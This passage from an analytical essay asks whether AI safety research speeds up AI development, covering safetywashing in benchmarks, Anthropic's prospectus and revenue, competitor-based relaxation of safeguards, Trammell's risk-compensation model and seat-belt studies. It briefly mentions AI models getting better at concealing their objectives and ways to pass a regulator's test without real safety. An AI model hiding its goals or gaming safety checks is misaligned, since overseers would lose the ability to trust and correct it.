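| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks the team examined correlated highly with models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which the team calls safetywashing. This would mislead people because more capable models did worse on some other safety benchmarks. They knew more about biological weapons and flattered users more.

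A benchmark's metric can matter as much as its subject. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%. Yet the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, gives them 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better, because it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

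Two newer studies found similar differences. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, which many developers report as a test of bias, correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. A score that counted both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

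That last figure was 0.85 for the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested, and it fell as they added more. With seven models, they also found an apparent trade-off between two safety measures (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues tested 26 models, but chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.2 in either direction in a sample of that size, and several of the models came from the same families. Their correlations near 0.8 are therefore much more reliable than their small ones.

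Two safety benchmarks can both have a low correlation with capability and still measure different kinds of safety. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly with each other. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses the *Safetywashing* data, reports that many of the benchmarks with low capability correlations also correlated weakly with each other, except for three jailbreak tests that agreed closely.

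### Why correlation doesn't prove reuse

Safety and capability scores can be highly correlated because greater capability raises a safety score (safetywashing) or because safety research makes models more capable (a capabilities externality). Safetywashing is the simplest explanation for most of the high values in the table, because larger models know more and so make fewer mistakes on TruthfulQA, whether or not anyone used a safety technique. A third factor, such as a developer's wealth, could also be responsible. A rich developer might buy more computing power and also do more safety training, so its models would score highly on both safety and capability even if neither improved the other.

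The direction of causation is also in question for whole fields. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the hypothesis that many safety techniques become possible only once models are capable enough to show the problem or support the solution. If so, safety advances would tend to follow capability advances without causing them.

The correlations Ren and colleagues report show that the usual tests can't distinguish methods for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check) from general improvements in capabilities. The researchers conclude that many of these methods are repackaged ways of improving capabilities, but establishing that would require testing the methods themselves.

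A low correlation doesn't rule out reuse, either. The analysis left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks, so it couldn't have detected the path from induction heads to H3.

### Evidence that would show reuse

A stronger case for direct reuse starts with citations that link a safety result to a design or training method. H3's citations are unusually explicit, but they can't show that its designers would have failed without the work on induction heads. Associative recall had been available since 2016, and someone trying to improve state space models might have tried it anyway.

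An ablation, which removes one component and repeats the measurement, comes closer to showing cause. It works well for a training technique, because researchers can train the same model with and without it and compare the two on capability tests, as Ouyang and colleagues did for RLHF. It works less well for an insight, because designers cannot unlearn an idea and repeat their work without it. Comparing H3 with Gated State Spaces measures what the new layer achieved, but how much of that layer came from interpretability is still a matter of judgement.

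The two models in an ablation should also use the same amount of computation, including any that the safety technique needs. Otherwise the gain may come from extra training. Equal-compute comparisons also let researchers convert a gain into time. With Hyena's 20% saving, a given amount of computation achieves what would otherwise take 1/0.8, or 1.25 times as much. If other research doubled the efficiency of training every 12 months, the field would need about four months to achieve the same gain (12 × log₂ 1.25 ≈ 3.9). This is an upper bound on what interpretability contributed through Hyena, because the team measured the saving on a small model, only developers who adopt the design benefit, and most of the design's ingredients came from elsewhere.

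None of these methods can detect risk offsetting, because it happens in a developer's decisions and need not change the model's abilities. Suppose a pathogen filter leads a developer to release a model in March instead of June. Designers of new architectures would have no reason to cite the filter, an ablation would show no capability gain from it, and scores on a benchmark for such filters might have almost no correlation with general capabilities.

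Choosing safety projects by how weakly their benchmarks correlate with general capabilities could make risk offsetting more likely. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve on their own. This should reduce direct reuse, but a developer can't fix such problems by training a bigger model, so they may also be the ones that keep a model off the market until safety research solves them.

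## Anthropic: safety as a selling point and a reason to compete

A safeguard that adds nothing to a model's abilities can still help pay for the next model, if customers buy the product because they trust it. This effect can't be seen in citations or ablations, but it might be visible in a company's accounts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the obvious company to examine because it has always presented itself as the most safety-conscious of the leading developers, and in autumn 2026 it disclosed its finances to sell shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic tells investors that it must weigh their profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. An amended version in November added third-quarter results.

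Product value speeds up AI in four steps: safety work makes a product more trusted, trust brings customers, money from customers and investors buys computing power, and computing power speeds up development. Anthropic's accounts contain a lot of information about the money and the computing power, but much less about why customers buy.

### Do customers pay for safety?

A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent figures or delete its files. A filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens protects the public, but the bank gains almost nothing from it and loses something if it also blocks harmless work. Reliability and the filter are both called "safety", so a company can have a valuable reputation for safety while some of its safeguards reduce its sales.

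Anthropic ran into this problem with Fable, one of its most capable models. Monitoring what customers do makes misuse easier to detect, but many businesses want zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of their prompts or the answers. According to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), such terms can matter more to business buyers than benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise, worked out with more than 100 customers, in which the records will be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable. These buyers cared a great deal about being able to trust Anthropic not to keep their data. Monitoring also gives them some protection, because it can expose a thief using a customer's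 stolen credentials.

Anthropic has also lost business by refusing some uses of its models. It would not let the US government use them for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a broader warning that the company's stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". A prospectus has to list possible risks, so these warnings don't show that safety loses Anthropic more customers than it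 wins.

Surveys of business buyers don't settle whether safety is a selling point either. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports an August survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building AI agents. Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. This order would be surprising if a reputation for safety decided most purchases, but the survey counted platforms rather than models, and a business that runs Claude through Google's platform may have named Google.

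Anthropic's revenue gives some indirect evidence. It was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates in *2026* (2026) that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times as much as the year before. On the crude assumption that both figures describe the same market, Anthropic would have quadrupled its revenue just by keeping its share, so its share roughly tripled. Trust in its safety might explain part of that tripling, but so might better models, its popular coding tool, or its marketing budget, which Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, puts at over $3 billion for the first half of the year.

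Most of the growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now pay roughly nine times as much. If that rate held for all revenue, those customers would account for about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion. They already trusted the company, so they most likely spent more because newer models could do more of their work. Trust may still have played a part, since a bank that has used a model for a year without trouble may give it more important work.

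Customers also seem to notice quickly when a rival's model is better. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to the relative quality of the models, since users disliked several versions of Claude and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. It also mentions Fable's data retention. This explanation is an informed guess, and price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off the quarter's revenue growth.

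It is impossible to tell from public figures how much of this revenue comes from safety and how much from capability. This is partly a problem of definition, because a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful, as RLHF showed. An experiment could still measure the value of a particular safeguard by offering similar buyers the same model at the same price with and without it. Anthropic may have accidentally run something close to this experiment when it gave eligible Fable customers zero data retention. If sales to those customers then rose, the increase would roughly indicate how much the earlier terms had reduced sales.

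### From revenue to faster development

The link between money and computing power is much easier to document. By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Rijo says these will run over the next two decades. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company is relying on customers it doesn't have yet.

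Much of this computing power will answer customers' requests, which doesn't make the next model arrive any sooner. Spending on model development is more relevant. According to Garfinkle, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing power for model research and development in the first half of 2026, or about 60% of its $16.3 billion revenue. Investors have contributed less to this spending than the size of their investment suggests. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The unspent money probably helps by reassuring suppliers who sign contracts lasting many years.

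Computing power speeds up development by allowing larger training runs and more experiments, and increasingly by running models that do the work of researchers and engineers. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. In the amended filing, it added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in the policy that ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. These statements support the last link in the chain, but they don't show how much each extra billion dollars speeds up development.

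A rough calculation shows why the unknown share of revenue due to safety matters so much. The table assumes that every dollar of sales led to 60 cents of spending on computing power for development. The last column also assumes that nine in ten customers attracted by safety would otherwise have bought from a rival that spends its revenue in the same way.

| Share of first-half revenue due to safety (assumed) | Development computing it paid for at Anthropic | Net addition across the industry |
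|---|---|---|
| 1% | $97 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $970 million | $97 million |
| 50% | $4.9 billion | $490 million |

A good reputation can make one company much richer without speeding up AI much overall, because most of the company's gain comes at the expense of competitors. Product value speeds up the industry mainly when it attracts customers who would not otherwise have bought AI, or when competitors respond to their losses by going faster.

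### Safety-minded founders

Some critics argue more broadly that people worried about AI sped it up by founding the companies that now lead the field. Shane Legg was already worried about the dangers of advanced AI when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Elon Musk and the other founders of OpenAI started it in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Seven OpenAI employees then left to start Anthropic in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts also played a role.

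This charge fits only loosely among the four routes, because a founder's motives aren't a safety result. But safety work did play a part, through hiring. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Some of them might never have joined a company they considered reckless. Their skills helped build some of the world's strongest models, and would have done so even if no customer had cared about safety.

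How much the founding of Anthropic sped up AI depends on what its founders would have done otherwise. Several had worked on GPT-3 and would probably have kept building large models at OpenAI, so at first the split mostly moved talent from one company to another. Anthropic more plausibly sped up AI later, once OpenAI and Google faced another well-funded competitor with its own supply of chips and customers. But without Anthropic, investors eager to fund a rival to OpenAI might have found another team.

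### The "race to the top"

In reply to the charge that Anthropic intensified the race, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company set out to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially and by making safety something on which companies compete. The argument is roughly that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, and that a small careful company has little influence on them, but one that wins customers and staff because of its care gives its rivals a selfish reason to copy it. On this view, such a company can also test safeguards on the most advanced models and tell lawmakers from experience that the safeguards are affordable.

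In September 2023 Anthropic published its policy of matching safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. This is the best evidence for the race to the top, but it isn't conclusive, because the British government had also asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

Anthropic's critics think the company has done more to speed up the race than to improve it. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September over safety, spoke to the crowd. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whose organisation sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows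 consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was relaying other people's opinions, but some of those researchers once considered the company an ally.

Anthropic's own plans partly support the critics. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company in that position has to match its competitors' speed to keep the influence its argument depends on. Anthropic could answer that withdrawing wouldn't stop its rivals and would leave the frontier to companies that care less about safety.

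The disagreement is therefore about what rivals copy. When Anthropic sells a model that is both safer and stronger, a competitor can win customers back by improving either quality, and will tend to choose the one that buyers notice and pay for. This could produce a race to the top in reliability, data security and resistance to hackers, since customers suffer when these fail. Competition is much less likely to improve safeguards against catastrophes that would mostly harm other people. To improve those safeguards, Anthropic would have to rely on persuading its rivals, its own staff or governments.

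### Cautious companies that fall behind

Safety research could also slow down only the cautious companies, because without regulation their competitors can ignore the measures it recommends. On this argument, the worst outcome is strong safety research with weak governance, because cautious companies keep adopting new measures that their competitors skip. With less research, cautious companies would use a few safeguards of their own and stay close enough to regain the lead through luck or a good idea.

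The direct delay may be small. If a test lengthens a cautious company's development cycle from 10 months to 11, the company would take more than nine years to fall a full generation behind. The argument therefore depends on investors, or AI systems that help build their successors, widening the gap. Judging by what Anthropic told its investors, AI's help with research is becoming more important.

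Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, mostly after the government had turned against it. Its dispute with the Pentagon is the usual example of a cautious company being penalized for its principles, and its revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. But this growth is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that cautious companies run out of money. Safety measures may still hold back the company's research more than its sales.

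### Relaxing safeguards when a rival does

Several companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor is less careful, which could help carelessness spread between companies and make caution spread less. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar provision in 2025, but promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

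*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, examines the reasoning behind these provisions. Companies often measure marginal risk, which is the danger their model adds to what would exist without it. GovAI considers this sensible in general. The provisions go further by including competitors' models in the baseline. The argument is that if a rival already sells a model that will help someone make a weapon, a second model with equally weak safeguards adds little danger.

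GovAI's first objection is that a company can't easily measure how capable a competitor's model is, or be sure that the model's safeguards are weaker, so it may relax its own by mistake. The reasoning also fails for accidents, which become more common as more people use a poorly protected model. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and a safeguard reduces seriously harmful medical advice from three cases per million users a month to one. With both safeguards in place, there are 200 cases a month. If one company drops its safeguard there are 400, and if the other follows there are 600, so the second company's decision does as much harm as the first's.

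The case for relaxing safeguards when a rival's are weaker is stronger when the risk is deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose the least protected model. But even then, it assumes that the rival's safeguards will stay weak. If the rival repairs them a month later, the criminal can switch to the company that relaxed its own.

GovAI also worries that standards could erode over time, either because one defection triggers several companies' provisions at once or because small reductions accumulate unnoticed. Either process would speed up release, since a company that drops a requirement no longer has to wait until it can meet it. This could happen even if no company wants a race, as long as each has resolved not to be the only one held back.

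### Remedies for product value and racing

Researchers who want to avoid helping to fund faster AI development can favour safety work that customers wouldn't pay for. A useful test is whether a business would switch suppliers to get the result. It might switch for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but probably not for a better way to detect a model that hides its objectives. Companies have less reason to fund work that doesn't attract customers, so outside researchers also add more by doing it. But what customers will pay for can change. Anthropic warned investors that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and a business that leaves AI agents unsupervised may come to want a way to detect this.

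Sharing a safeguard with every developer would stop any one of them from using it to win customers from the others. The safeguard would still have some product value, because the whole industry would become more trustworthy and might sell more.

Rules that apply to all developers deal more directly with the effects on competition. If the law requires every developer to run a test, a cautious company no longer falls behind rivals that would have skipped it. A legal minimum would also limit how far a company could relax its safeguards in response to a rival. Both benefits depend on the rules being enforced and covering foreign competitors. Anthropic seems to want rules of this kind, since Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out most forms of pacing unless the whole industry takes part.

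Common rules may do little to stop AI companies from spending their revenue on computing power, and could give them more revenue to spend. People fly more readily because they trust aviation regulators, and a well-regulated AI industry might likewise attract customers who now stay away. Companies would still spend the extra revenue on computing power unless the rules also limited how much of that revenue could go to development.

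## One developer's choice between capability and safety

Revenue limits how much development a company can pay for, but a company that fears a catastrophe may develop AI more slowly than its revenue allows. New safety work can persuade such a company to speed up even if the work attracts no customers. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* models this choice mathematically for a single developer, so risk offsetting can be studied without racing.

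### How the model works

The model has four quantities:

- S is the amount of safety work that people outside the company have done.
- C is how capable the developer's AI is and how widely the developer deploys it. One unit of C is whatever increase the developer values at one unit, and C = 0 is the highest level that carries no risk at all.
- P is the probability of survival, meaning that the AI doesn't cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction.
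- k is how much better the developer considers life at C = 0 than the catastrophe, whose value is set at zero.

Trammell mainly uses the formula P = e^(−C/S). Only the ratio of capability to safety work matters here, so if both double, the danger stays the same. The developer gets C + k if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't, so it chooses the C that maximises P(C + k). The derivative of this with respect to C is

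e^(−C/S) × (1 − (C + k)/S),

which equals zero when C + k = S. The developer therefore chooses C = S − k, and the probability of survival is P = e^(−(1 − k/S)). If S is no greater than k, any risk is a bad bet. The developer then stays at C = 0, and survival is certain.

The effect of more safety work depends on k. If k is 0, the developer considers life without risky AI no better than the catastrophe. The developer then raises C in exact proportion to S, so the probability of survival stays at e^(−1), or about 37%, no matter how much safety work anyone does.

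If k is above 0, which Trammell considers the more typical case, safety work makes survival less likely. Suppose, with numbers that are illustrative rather than estimates of real risks, that k is 1. If S rises from 2 to 4, the developer raises C from 1 to 3, and P falls from 0.61 to 0.47. If the developer had kept C at 1, P would have risen to 0.78.

Safety work helps only if k is below 0, meaning that the developer considers life without risky AI worse than the catastrophe. With k at −1, the same increase in S raises P from 0.22 to 0.29.

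Doubling safety work triples capability in this example because k stays fixed. The developer adds capability until the proportional gain in value from a little more, 1/(C + k), equals the proportional loss in survival, 1/S. Doubling S halves that loss, so the developer continues until C + k has doubled, from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C rises from 1 to 3. Trammell gives aviation as a real example of the same logic. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do today.

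These numbers also show how safety work can make the developer better off and everyone else worse off, which illustrates the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe. When S rises from 2 to 4, the developer's expected value, P(C + k), rises from 1.21 to 1.89. Suppose the rest of society values AI's benefits just as the developer does but puts k at 10, perhaps because it cares more about future generations. Society would get 10 if the developer stayed at C = 0. Under the developer's actual choices, society's expected value is 6.67 at S = 2 and falls to 6.14 at S = 4.

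### Fixed tolerance and the shape of the risk

If a developer instead insists on a fixed survival probability of P = 0.9, it chooses C = −S × ln 0.9, or about 0.105 S. Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 doubles capability from 0.21 to 0.42, and survival stays at 90%. This developer runs much less risk than the one that weighs gains against danger.

These results depend partly on the formula for P. A commenter objected that some uses of AI clearly pose no threat of catastrophe, but P = e^(−C/S) implies some danger as soon as C rises above zero. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable harmless system. He also tried P = 1 − C²/S, in which a small step beyond that point adds almost no risk. With k at 0, the chance of survival is again constant, this time at two thirds. With k at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 still reduces the chance of survival, but only from 85% to 81%. The effect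 has the same direction under both formulas but a very different size, and nobody knows the true formula for AI.

In both formulas, safety work protects most at high levels of capability, so it lets the developer have more capability at the same risk. Trammell therefore suggests, other things being equal, making the moderately capable system that a developer was going to release anyway much safer, without doing the same for the more powerful one it is holding back. This advice is hard to accept for anyone who thinks developers will eventually release the powerful system regardless.

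### Adding a capability limit

So far we have assumed that the developer could always gain by raising C. In reality it has a capability limit, the most capable system it could build or would want to release if it ignored safety. Suppose that k is 1 and the limit is 1.5. The developer follows the old rule, C = S − 1, until S reaches 2.5, when the probability of survival has fallen to 55%. After that C stays at 1.5, so further safety work reduces the risk, and the probability of survival rises to 69% at S = 4.

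Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical. Aviation again fits, because early improvements led more people to fly, while later ones greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. Passengers would gain little from flying as recklessly as possible beyond a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved.

Heroin may be an example of the opposite. Far fewer people use it than alcohol, largely because it is so dangerous, and it causes fewer deaths. Trammell thinks that if someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people than alcohol does now.

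Trammell's model doesn't include direct reuse, but a simple extension can add it. Suppose that the safety work also contains an insight that lets the developer build more capable systems, which raises the limit from 1.5 to 2. The table shows the results with k at 1:

| Safety work (S) | C with no limit | Survival with no limit | Survival with a limit of 1.5 | Survival with a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
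| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 2 | 51% | 61% | 51% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 69% | 61% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 83% | 78% |

At S = 2, the higher limit changes nothing because the developer was already choosing to stay at C = 1. At S = 4, it lowers survival from 69% to 61%, the same level as at S = 2. Direct reuse therefore matters when the developer is held back by technical limits, while offsetting matters when it is holding back out of caution.

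The same distinction applies to remedies. Keeping the insight secret would have no effect at S = 2 but would raise survival by eight percentage points at S = 4. A rule that held C at 1 would do more, because survival would then rise from 61% to 78% as S went from 2 to 4, whether or not the insight leaked.

This extension assumes that direct reuse affects only the limit. A safety technique that makes AI cheaper to build could also tempt a cautious developer to take more risk, because the same danger would bring a larger profit. If each system became worth twice as much to the developer at S = 2, the developer would choose a system 50% more powerful (1.5 instead of 1 on the old scale), and the chance of survival would fall from 61% to 47%. The sharp turn at the limit is also artificial. As Trammell points out, the last small gains in profit before the limit may require large increases in capability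 and therefore in risk, so even a developer close to its limit probably holds back slightly.

### When the developer misjudges the risk

People often explain risk compensation as overconfidence, but every developer so far has had an accurate view of the danger. Mistaken beliefs can make offsetting stronger or weaker, or leave it much the same. The next table follows Trammell's method of putting the developer's belief into the formula in place of S. The developer chooses C according to what it believes, and the percentages show the true chance of survival, with k at 1 and no limit:

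| What the developer uses in place of S | Survival at S = 2 | Survival at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S (an accurate belief) | 61% | 47% |
| 2S | 22% | 17% |
| S² | 22% | 2% |
| √S | 81% | 78% |

When S = 2, the developers that use 2S and S² are equally overconfident. Both believe that S is 4 and choose C = 3. When the true S doubles to 4, the 2S developer believes it is 8 and the S² developer believes it is 16, so the S² developer raises capability much further. Offsetting therefore depends less on a developer's general optimism than on whether the developer exaggerates how much the latest safety work has achieved.

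A commenter concluded that when people overestimate how much a project has reduced risk, it is worth correcting them. Tests for dangerous abilities can do this. Trammell treats these tests separately from work that makes systems safer, because they can make a developer more cautious without creating a safety gain that it could offset by taking more risk.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could tell a laboratory's leaders from outside safety researchers by how they would trade capability against safety, since many safety researchers also expect enormous benefits from AI. On this view, the two groups disagree mostly about how large the risk is, rather than about values. Trammell thought that their values differ too, and expected people who care mainly about the next few decades to be more likely to work on capabilities than people who care about the very long term.

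### Time lags and current restraint

In the model, outsiders finish their safety work before the developer chooses C. If the developer chose first and couldn't revise the choice, there would be no offsetting, and all the safety work would reduce the risk. Reality is in between, because a company needs time to notice a safety result, trust it and train a more powerful system. A system released during that delay is safer than it would have been. With the earlier numbers, its chance of causing no catastrophe is 78% instead of 61%.

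Delays also make offsetting hard to detect. A researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a safety paper can't conclude that none will follow.

Outside safety work can also achieve less than it seems to if it replaces a developer's own. A developer that planned to build a safeguard might cancel the project when a university releases one for free. Trammell calls this crowding out and excludes it from the model, since the developer reduces its own S without raising C. Crowding out doesn't speed up release, though the engineers who would have built the safeguard may move to work that does.

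The objection that developers may not be holding back at all, raised against Wei Dai's argument, also applies to this model. A commenter under *Notes on risk compensation* saw no "meaningful restraint" in the industry and thought there might never be any. In the model, developers who show no restraint are at their capability limit, where safety work simply reduces the risk. Trammell largely agreed about the industry at the time, but thought the situation could well change once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Specific decisions, such as Anthropic's to release one model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos with different safeguards, are a better guide to how much developers hold back now than a general impression of the industry.

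The commenter also argued that if developers do become cautious, the main danger will come from the least worried one. Much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which would make such an outlier less likely. Some safety work could therefore be valuable precisely when offsetting is strongest. This applies only to work that helps people judge the danger, which a filter that simply makes a product safer may not do.

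### Safety that satisfies other people

The developer in Trammell's model cares about actual survival, and even mistaken developers are trying to estimate it. Real companies also adopt safety measures to satisfy employees, customers and governments. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this difference matters. It discusses a model in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. One way to measure this budget is by speed. For example, a developer might accept safeguards that slow all its work by 20%.

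Whether better safety techniques speed up AI depends on what the developer holds constant, the slowdown it will accept or the risk it will tolerate. A developer that always accepts a 20% slowdown gets more safety when techniques improve but goes no faster, so there is no offsetting. If it has a fixed risk tolerance instead, it can reach the same level of safety as before with a 10% slowdown, and so go faster.

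Redwood Research describes two kinds of developer that would spend the budget efficiently, on the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they use. The first shares the safety advocates' views but is in a hurry, perhaps because it fears that a rival a year behind will catch up. The second doesn't share those views but makes concessions up to a limit, for example because valued employees might otherwise resign, and it lets the safety advocates choose the measures. More effective techniques help in both cases.

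Developers are less likely to trade safety against usefulness efficiently when the pressure for safety comes from people with other priorities. A company criticized by staff who haven't thought much about the subject will choose the easiest way to calm them. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on dangers they can explain to their audience. A law may require measures that legislators chose years earlier, partly because inspectors could check them. In all these cases, whether the company adopts a technique depends only loosely on how much it reduces risk.

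If researchers find an easy way to pass a regulator's test without making the system any safer, the company can release a more powerful system at greater risk. In Trammell's model, if C rises from 1 to 1.5 while S stays at 2, the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%. A technique that greatly reduces the true risk may also fail to bring a release forward if the regulator doesn't recognise it.

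Under a law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover, the company would again choose efficiently, because it would look for the cheapest way to actually reduce risk. But it could also use any further safety progress to build more capable AI while staying at the cap, instead of lowering the risk. Redwood Research doubts that governments will pass such a law in a useful form. It expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed those figures would do something much more drastic than set a limit. Where a legal threshold does exist, it therefore expects the problem to be inaccurate risk assessments rather than a threshold that is too high.

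### Evidence from ordinary driving

Nobody has measured risk offsetting among AI developers, but economists have studied whether drivers do it for half a century. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that American safety rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. Peltzman concluded from national trends in road deaths that extra deaths among people outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the analysis and noted that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

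Later work with similar data mostly found less offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the direct benefits of the safety devices seemed to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none.

National trends are poor evidence of a safety rule's effect, because many other things change at the same time. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) has a better design. It compares states with and without a seat belt law in the same year, using data from 1983 to 1997. This was possible because states adopted their laws at different times. New York introduced the first in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had one before 1998.

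Cohen and Einav looked for offsetting by counting deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts can't protect these people, so if they die more often when more drivers wear belts, drivers have probably become less careful. Simple comparisons show this pattern, but people tend to wear belts when driving is dangerous, so the danger could explain both the belt use and the deaths. When Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws, higher use reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among everyone else.

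*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Most of the paper's tests found no change in deaths outside cars. Some did, especially when states with larger populations were given more weight, so the question isn't entirely settled.

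These results rule out complete offsetting under seat belt laws. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. A fall of 5% to 9% in occupant deaths saves roughly 1,750 to 3,150 lives a year, even after counting belted drivers who die in any extra crashes. Deaths outside cars would have had to rise by 35% to 63% to cancel that gain, and a rise that large would very likely have shown up in these studies.

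Partial offsetting is harder to rule out. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that crash tests and police accident reports suggest seat belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find reductions of around 10%. They attribute the difference largely to methods that ignore how drivers behave before a crash.

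Much of this gap, however, arises because a law changes the behaviour of only some drivers. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 30% of people wore belts where there was no law, and the stricter kind of law raised belt use by 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45% and nobody drives differently, deaths should fall by about 11%. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5% to 9%, so between a fifth and just over half of the expected benefit is missing. Offsetting could explain some of the shortfall. So could the tendency of cautious people to obey the law first, since they were already less likely to die in a crash.

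Studies of other safety devices have had mixed results. Maheshri and Winston cite their earlier work with Mannering, in which riskier driving seemed to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* reviews studies of bicycle helmets. One of them found that men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't, and another found no effect on speed.

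Trammell thinks some studies find nothing because drivers take years to notice that their cars are safer. That may be true of airbags, but it is less convincing for seat belts. Anderson and colleagues followed states for decades, and the fall in occupant deaths was larger four or more years after a strict law than in its first year. But they measured deaths per mile travelled, so if people responded to safer cars by driving more, the extra deaths wouldn't show up. That extra driving is an example of wider use, which is half of what C means in Trammell's model.

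### Evidence from motor racing

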